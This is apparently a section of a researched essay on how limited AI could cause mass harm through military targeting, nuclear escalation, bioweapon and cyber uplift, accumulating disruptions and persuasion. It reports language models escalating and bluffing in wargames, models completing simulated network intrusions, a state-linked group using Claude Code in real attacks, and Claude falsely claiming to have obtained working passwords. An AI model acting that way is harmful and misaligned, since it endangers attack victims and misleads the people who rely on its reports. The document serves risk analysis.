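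A more accurate system could let through as many mistakes as a worse one if its users stop checking it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Its users know that it often fails, so they check carefully and catch 80 of the errors, which leaves 20. A better version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but its users have stopped checking, so all 20 get through. If commanders then trust it enough to triple the number of strikes, the number of mistakes triples as well.

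This is an illustration, and better software might still reduce the total in practice. But the people meant to supply judgment may supply less of it as the tool improves, which weakens the argument that institutions will contain AI's harms.

### Escalation and nuclear decisions

AI can also do harm by making a war larger. If one side can find and strike targets in minutes, the other has less time to work out whether an attack is limited or the start of something worse. This adds to the pressure to escalate early that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. The Iran war shows that a war can open this fast, but not how two nuclear powers would behave.

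An AI system that works poorly could also be dangerous if people act on a false belief about what it can do. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider ran wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that might disable the enemy's nuclear command, and were told that its effects were uncertain. *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* reports that players routinely overestimated the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the weapon. Schneider fears that AI could inspire the same overconfidence, especially since many AI systems' answers sound more certain than they should.

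Leaders facing a nuclear attack already have very little time to decide how to respond, since a missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about 30 minutes. AI might help if it recognised false alarms or gave leaders a clearer picture sooner. But automation bias would be hardest to correct here. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles and partly because the system was new and he distrusted it. An officer with a much more reliable system might have believed the warning.

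In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If both countries abide by this, their AI systems will not decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they could still give bad advice to the human who decides. Schneider raises the possibility that a dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer an AI system to make sure that a nuclear order is carried out, in which case human reluctance would no longer be a safeguard.

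### What happens when language models play at war

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries in a simulation lasting 14 turns. Each turn, a country chose from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and countries tended to build up arms even when the scenario began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the model most prone to them was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no army would sensibly use as an adviser.

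Kenneth Payne ran a more demanding simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models often bluffed, and threats provoked retaliation more often than they made the other side back down. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive in games with one. A user who had tested it only without a deadline would have misjudged how it would act under one.

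The 95% figure sounds more alarming than it should. The scenarios began with a nuclear crisis, a few design choices could have pushed the models towards escalation, and nothing real was at stake. No people played the same games for comparison. People aren't reliably restrained in wargames either, as Schneider's players showed.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of simulated teams run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much of the general approach but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' behaviour depended on the instructions, but their choices barely changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor substitutes for real people.

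These experiments are better evidence about the advice a language model would give than about what would happen in a war, because no government is known to let a model decide when to use force. Claude was already helping to rank targets in Iran, and officers may start asking such systems what an enemy will do next. The simulations suggest that the answers could depend on how the question is worded and how much time is available, and that a model could recommend escalation where an experienced person would not.

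### Cheap autonomous weapons as weapons of mass killing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. If software can find and attack people without a pilot, a killer needs fewer willing helpers and is limited mainly by how many drones he can buy and launch.

The costs make this plausible for a state. A million small drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, about as much as five or six advanced fighter jets. If one in ten killed somebody, 100,000 people would die. If 70% did, which is near the success rate Bondar reports for drones with autonomous navigation, 700,000 would die. Both rates are assumptions. Most civilians can't jam signals or shoot back as soldiers in Ukraine do, but most can go indoors. Bondar's figure also covers only drones whose pilots have already picked a target.

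Such an attack would be one of the worst massacres in history, but its death toll would be far below Muehlhauser's threshold of 15% of humanity, which is now about 1.2 billion people. Killing that many would take about 1.8 billion drones even at the 70% rate, nearly 900 times as many as Ukraine bought in 2024. Drones also have short ranges, so somebody would have to carry them close to the victims, and unlike a pathogen, they don't multiply after release. Autonomous drones could therefore cause harm on a transformative scale only indirectly, for example by starting a war between nuclear powers or helping a government hold power permanently.

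Large massacres also don't require advanced technology. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. The killing required a great many participants, and autonomous weapons could make the most difference by reducing that number. A government that couldn't persuade enough of its soldiers to kill civilians might manage with a few loyal units and a large stock of drones. Current software is poor at telling soldiers from civilians, but a government that wanted to kill everyone in a district wouldn't need it to. It would still need factories, transport and launch crews, so some people could refuse, though far fewer than in 1994.

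## Whether limited AI lets small groups cause mass harm

Pathogens and computer worms, unlike drones, copy themselves, so a few people who knew how to make one could do enormous harm. Very few people know how, and most of them work in laboratories, companies and armed forces that train and supervise them. If AI could replace that skill and organisation, attackers would no longer need an institution behind them, and institutions would do much less to limit the harm.

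### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball.

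Bostrom illustrates it with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists might try to keep the method secret, but students would eventually work it out, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from its territory. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

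The danger in this story comes partly from the bomb and partly from the way the world is organised. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No authority can reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

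The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, which is also Muehlhauser's threshold, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

A simple calculation shows how much the scarcity of skill protects against mass harm. Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would devastate civilisation if they could. If one person in a million has the necessary skill, and the two groups overlap only by chance, the expected number of people with both the intent and the skill is 0.0008. If a new tool gives the skill to one person in a thousand, that number rises to 0.8, and at one in a hundred it is 8. The increase comes entirely from more people having the skill, because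 the number of people with the intent and the power of the weapon stay the same.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is leading to anything like nuclear weapons that are easy to make, and warns about relying too heavily on governance to prevent that outcome.

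Limited AI could help small groups cause mass harm by making the worst uses of grey technologies, such as biology and hacking, much easier, even if it doesn't invent a black ball. But Bostrom's imaginary bomb needs common materials as well as simple instructions, and AI can supply only the instructions.

### Why bioweapons programmes have struggled

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but someone who has only read the recipe can't. In a biology laboratory, tacit knowledge includes keeping a culture free of contamination and recognizing unhealthy cells at a glance. People usually learn these skills by working beside someone who already has them.

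The best-known failure is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a great deal of money and scientifically trained members. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to make biological weapons. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but killed nobody, because it had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. It then turned to chemical weapons, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped to kill.

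States have had similar trouble. Iraq produced large quantities of biological agents before the Gulf War but never developed a good way to spread them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied several programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), blames both a lack of tacit knowledge and bad management. Secrecy keeps specialists from talking to one another, and frightened subordinates hide their mistakes. When the Soviet Union moved production of an existing anthrax weapon to a new plant, written instructions were not enough. Experienced staff had to move there too, and the work still took years.

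But the Soviet programme eventually succeeded, with tens of thousands of employees. One expert may also be enough for a smaller attack. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years at an army laboratory and had acted alone. The suspect died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence weaker than the FBI had claimed. If the FBI was right, he didn't need an organisation to carry out the attack, though he had learned his skills while working for one.

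Judging by this history, AI could play two roles. It could teach a novice what a mentor would have taught him, or it could help an expert with the parts of the work outside his speciality. The second may be more dangerous, because the AI would replace colleagues who might refuse to help or might call the police.

### Testing chatbots on novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these roles in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

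The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented stages in making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but the virus they used isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no methods and no help beyond safety training. The participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

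Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

AI seems to have helped a little with the separate stages. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In the tasks that Hong and colleagues broke into steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. After seeing the results, they combined the data in a statistical model, which estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a more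 than twofold benefit, but hardly with a tenfold benefit.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

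The results also don't fit the usual account of tacit knowledge very well. Growing cells is considered a classic hands-on skill, yet more than half of the novices learned it without a mentor or AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show people what to do with their hands. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. These were errors of knowledge, which newer models tend to fix. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems, specialised in biology, that make fewer such errors.

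So the trial is good evidence about novices using the chatbots of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about novices using current agents. No similar trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial also provides almost no evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this ability may be why trained researchers have got more out of AI than the trial's participants did.

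Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, build a laboratory, connect the stages into one project and keep it secret. The trial also simplified the DNA task. Its success rates therefore don't measure a novice's chance of making a weapon, with or without AI.

The trial is still a useful check on forecasts. The biosecurity experts estimated a 1.5% yearly risk of a large epidemic, assuming that language models could match top virologists at laboratory problems. Models had already beaten experts on several written tests of this kind before the trial. If excellent answers help novices so little in the laboratory, forecasts that rely on such tests are probably too high for novices, though they may be about right for people with training.

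### Models that design biology

Chatbots are general-purpose, while the clearest narrow systems in this field are biological design models, which learn from genetic sequences or molecular structures and propose new ones. Such a model can't explain a laboratory method or plan a project. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots could increase the number of people able to do harm, while design models could increase the worst harm a skilled person can do.

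Two published experiments suggest what narrow models can contribute. In 2022 scientists at a small drug company reported that they had taken a model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. The scientists made none of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked or how hard they would have been to produce. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model trained on genomes to design about 300 versions of a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of them worked. The researchers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

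These experiments support the claim that a narrow system can be superhuman at a dangerous task, since no person could design 300 genomes by hand and expect any to function. But the bacterial viruses came from an expert laboratory, which chose a well-understood starting point and tested every design. Design models seem to greatly increase the abilities of capable institutions, as AI does in war. They would help a small group much less unless it included experts or had a chatbot that could run the design models and interpret the results. General agents can increasingly operate specialist software, so the distinction between the two kinds of risk may not last.

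Anthropic assesses its models' ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons separately from their ability to help make novel ones. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic scientific training make known weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025. In its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

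These judgments are informative but hard to interpret. "We can't rule it out" is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean that anyone has seen a novice succeed. The companies also set their own thresholds and have a commercial interest in what they conclude. Anthropic's concern about well-resourced attackers applies only partly to small groups, which usually lack money, equipment and trained staff.

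### From Stuxnet to a $168 attack

AI can carry out a cyberattack as well as advise on one. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, shows how much organisation a major cyberattack once required. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has officially admitted it. It used four Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft, and stolen digital certificates that made it look legitimate. Its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the machinery at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges. After years of work, they destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

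Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much of an attack AI can now do alone. It builds simulated computer networks, called ranges, and lets models try to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished 6 of 10 in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

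The Last Ones was a fairly easy target. The models began with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no deliberately included way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two general-purpose OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

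| Range | Model | AISI's report | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

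The models had to do research to succeed, forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A small group can easily afford that, while hiring a team of expert hackers would cost far more.

Even so, the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Security software was running, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The test may also understate the danger. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity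 test* (2026), and it didn't measure what a model could do with a human expert guiding it.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes similar points in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This matters because a small group willing to attack any organisation can choose a poorly protected one.

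### What AI-assisted attacks have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If that is typical, human operators' limited attention protects less against hacking than it would against a plan to seize power. But only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

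Attacks on governments followed in autumn 2026. The European Commission had to shut down several applications during what it called an AI-generated campaign. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers used ARTEX, a free tool in which a language model runs most of the attack. Hackers linked to China and North Korea have also used it. In Canada, intruders breached a system for issuing export permits. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) adds that an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department forced some of its services offline.

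Canada's government said that the attackers mostly used familiar techniques and well-known flaws, but that AI let them move faster and left defenders less time to respond. The visible damage was modest. Canada restored the permit system three days after discovering the breach, and the European Commission had most of its applications running again within a month of detecting the attack. The governments may not yet know, or may not have said, what information the intruders took.

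In the largest recent loss, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital currency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) found no evidence at first that they had used AI. Binance later reported that AI had played a part, in preliminary findings summarised in Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. The thieves had prepared for months and had tricked one developer with a fake job interview. They then used his computer and Binance's own internal AI tool to reach other engineers' machines.

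The FBI blamed hackers linked to North Korea, a state with long experience of such thefts. Some of the specialists interviewed by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz for *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* thought North Korea could probably have done it without AI. If so, AI's contribution to the loss might be close to zero on the counterfactual test. One of them, Joshua Saxe, added that many more people can now attempt such a theft. That may well be true, but in the known cases, no small independent group has yet used AI to do what only a state could do before.

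AI-assisted attacks have not clearly done more damage than older ones. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost about $10 billion by the American government's estimate. Few cyberattacks have killed anybody directly, though a London hospital trust concluded that delays after a ransomware attack in 2024 had contributed to a patient's death. To kill on a very large scale, attackers would have to disable something like an electricity grid for months. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts, but the simulated network was undefended.

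### When better AI helps the defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend. AI makes attacks easier to carry out, but defenders can use the same AI, so the balance may not shift towards attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. At low investment, both sides miss many gaps, so extra effort helps the attacker find ones that are still open. As investment grows, the defender closes nearly all of them, and the attacker's extra effort mostly finds gaps that the defender has already closed.

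As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good AI, so each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if everyone installs every fix | Average usable flaws if organisations install 80% of fixes |
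|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

In the middle column, better AI first makes the program more dangerous and then makes it safe. In the last column, where many fixes go uninstalled, the danger falls by only about a third from its peak. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that the optimistic result assumes companies invest in defence. WannaCry, the malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

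The model also leaves out the extra code that programmers now write with AI. New code brings new flaws, so defenders may never reach the point where they have found almost all of them. However, developers can give defenders early access to a powerful AI model, and a program's owners can search its source code, which attackers often can't see.

Openly discussing software flaws also tends to help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that flaws are hard to keep secret and that programmers who learn about them can fix them. By contrast, armies don't publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders would be unlikely to suggest improvements.

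### Why a pandemic is harder to fix than software

Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than fixing a flaw in software. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines within hours, at almost no cost, and it will work in nearly all of them. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories, refrigerated transport and clinics, and then people have to agree to take it. Scientists at Moderna designed their COVID-19 vaccine in about two days once they had the virus's genetic sequence, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Regulators first authorised a vaccine from a Western company about 11 months after that, by which time the disease had killed well over a million people.

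Better AI may not protect the side that has it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good model of proteins might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

But attackers in biology can't learn by trial and error as hackers can. A hacker's AI agent can fail a hundred times in a night and try again for a few hundred dollars. A failed culture takes days or weeks to replace, and nobody can test whether a new pathogen spreads between people without releasing it or infecting human subjects. A contagious disease would also reach the attacker's own friends and country, which deters anyone with a political aim, though not the few people Bostrom describes who would destroy civilisation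 whatever the consequences for themselves.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the offense-defense balance favours overall, because the term can refer to how often people attack, how much damage they do, or how hard it is to succeed. Comparing cyberattacks with engineered pandemics supports this doubt. Limited AI has already made cyberattacks easier, but their victims have usually recovered. There is much weaker evidence that it makes pandemics easier to cause, but a single successful attempt could kill more people than every cyberattack in history. By Bostrom's definition, a vulnerability can exist even if attacks rarely succeed, provided each success is destructive enough. Making trained biologists slightly more capable could therefore matter more than making hackers much more capable.

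The most promising defences in biology act before an outbreak. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own machines. This is the kind of restriction on materials that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Many suppliers already use software to check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported using design models to rewrite known toxins on a computer, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. After its makers revised it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But the check protects people only if every supplier uses it, and many countries don't require suppliers to check orders.

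## Whether smaller harms add up or become permanent

Victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks have usually recovered within weeks, and no attack so far has come close to killing 15% of humanity. But limited AI can do several kinds of harm at once, and together they might be catastrophic even if each is bounded. A harm that starts small could also be worse than a large one if nobody can undo it.

### How separate disruptions could lead to collapse

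In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

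The accumulative process runs roughly like this:

1. Different AI systems cause local disruptions. A trading program destabilises a market, for example, or a fake video starts a riot.
2. The effects spread, because economies, governments and armies depend on one another.
3. The disruptions make one another worse. If a government responds to unrest with more surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with still more.
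4. Society gets worse at correcting its problems. Eventually a shock that it could once have absorbed brings down several systems together.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fakes are so common that public debate barely works. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't organise a joint response because each has a crisis at home and few people believe what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

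A blackout on that scale would be a disaster for any society, but in the story society can't recover because of the earlier damage. The collapse doesn't require superintelligence, but the AI barely counts as limited, since systems that can do 40% of jobs aren't far short of doing most paid work. Everything also goes wrong in the story, so it can show how a collapse might happen but not how likely one is.

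### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a fuller account of why society might lose its ability to cope. To rule out the usual takeover scenario, he assumes that no government or company becomes so dominant that it can ignore united opposition from the rest of the world, and that no AI agent pursues a goal as insatiably as the paperclip maximiser. He also assumes that change is fast, but that people can still follow it with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. He lets AI become much more capable and widespread, however, so some of the systems he has in mind may no longer be limited.

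He then claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that together these will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. He also claims that the combined harm will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail without predicting that it will.

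Most of the argument depends on how the harms interact. Bales suggests four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. People who hoped to join the elite and can't may try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left behind.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust governments and hospitals. At its peaks, COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity.
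- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to fix the damage.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

He sees three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. A few people might gain so much power that they keep it for a very long time. People might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls the overall result. Or a power-seeking AI might take over a society too divided to stop it. Limited AI could plausibly help a few people gain power. The other two outcomes seem to require systems that can run most of an economy or that seek power for themselves.

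These outcomes are also in tension, because a collapse requires governments to become weak, while lasting dictatorship requires at least one of them to become very strong. Bales recognises this in a note, suggesting that AI might weaken a state enough for a coup, after which its new rulers rebuild it. That could happen, but it requires a more specific sequence of events than a general decline does.

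### What the models need to overcome

The main objection to both models is that societies repair damage and adapt while the harm is still happening. Neither the Black Death nor the world wars had a lasting effect on the long-run trends that Muehlhauser charted. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become a global one, as COVID-19 did. That is true, but the pandemic is also an example of recovery. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year. Scientists and manufacturers relied on the same international connections to develop and distribute vaccines.

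In a simple model of how harms accumulate, disruptions add a fixed amount of damage each year, and institutions repair a fixed share of all existing damage. Total damage stops growing when it equals the yearly addition divided by the share repaired, because repairs then match additions. In this model, society collapses if damage passes 50.

| Case | New damage each year | Share repaired each year | Level where damage settles |
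|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| AI doubles the disruptions | 8 | 20% | 40 |
| AI halves the rate of repair | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| AI does both | 8 | 10% | 80 |
| Disruptions double, but people learn to repair faster | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The numbers in this example are invented. Doubling the disruptions adds 20 points of damage, as does halving the rate of repair, and society survives either change. Together they add 60 points, and society collapses. Bales describes this kind of interaction. In the last row, faster repair completely cancels out the extra disruption, which is why adaptation is such a serious objection.

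A steady stream of harm from AI would cause permanent damage only if AI also weakened people's ability to repair the damage, or caused new kinds of harm faster than people could learn from the old ones. This would have to happen in most of the world, since otherwise unaffected countries could help the rest recover.

Nobody has measured these rates. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations, and monitoring to detect when society is approaching a threshold, but has not yet built either. Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits. He does note that AI might strengthen cyber defence or make governments more capable, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving out the benefits is reasonable in a study of how things could go badly wrong, but it means his model can't be used to tell whether damage would outpace repair.

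### How persuasive AI is

Disinformation matters in both models because people who disagree about the facts can't agree on a response. It is also one of the few components researchers have tested directly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

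The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers among the expert groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
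| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

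AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as the restricted version. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a propagandist with such a system would lose little by lying.

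The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This result is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have no meaningful advantage in persuading people to act against their own interests, because the sum was tiny and many people like giving to charity.

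Most of the effect on attitudes then wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but the researchers didn't test that. They also paid participants to talk about politics for 15 minutes, which few voters will do unpaid.

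### Whether persuasion changes elections

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that commentators overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections, largely because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Most political messages reach people who are barely paying attention. The paper cites a review of 40 field experiments in American general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

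Government Technology reports that the Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023. The institute identified AI interference in only 19 and found no clear sign of a significant change in any result. But it compared results with opinion polls, which are often wrong by enough to hide a small effect.

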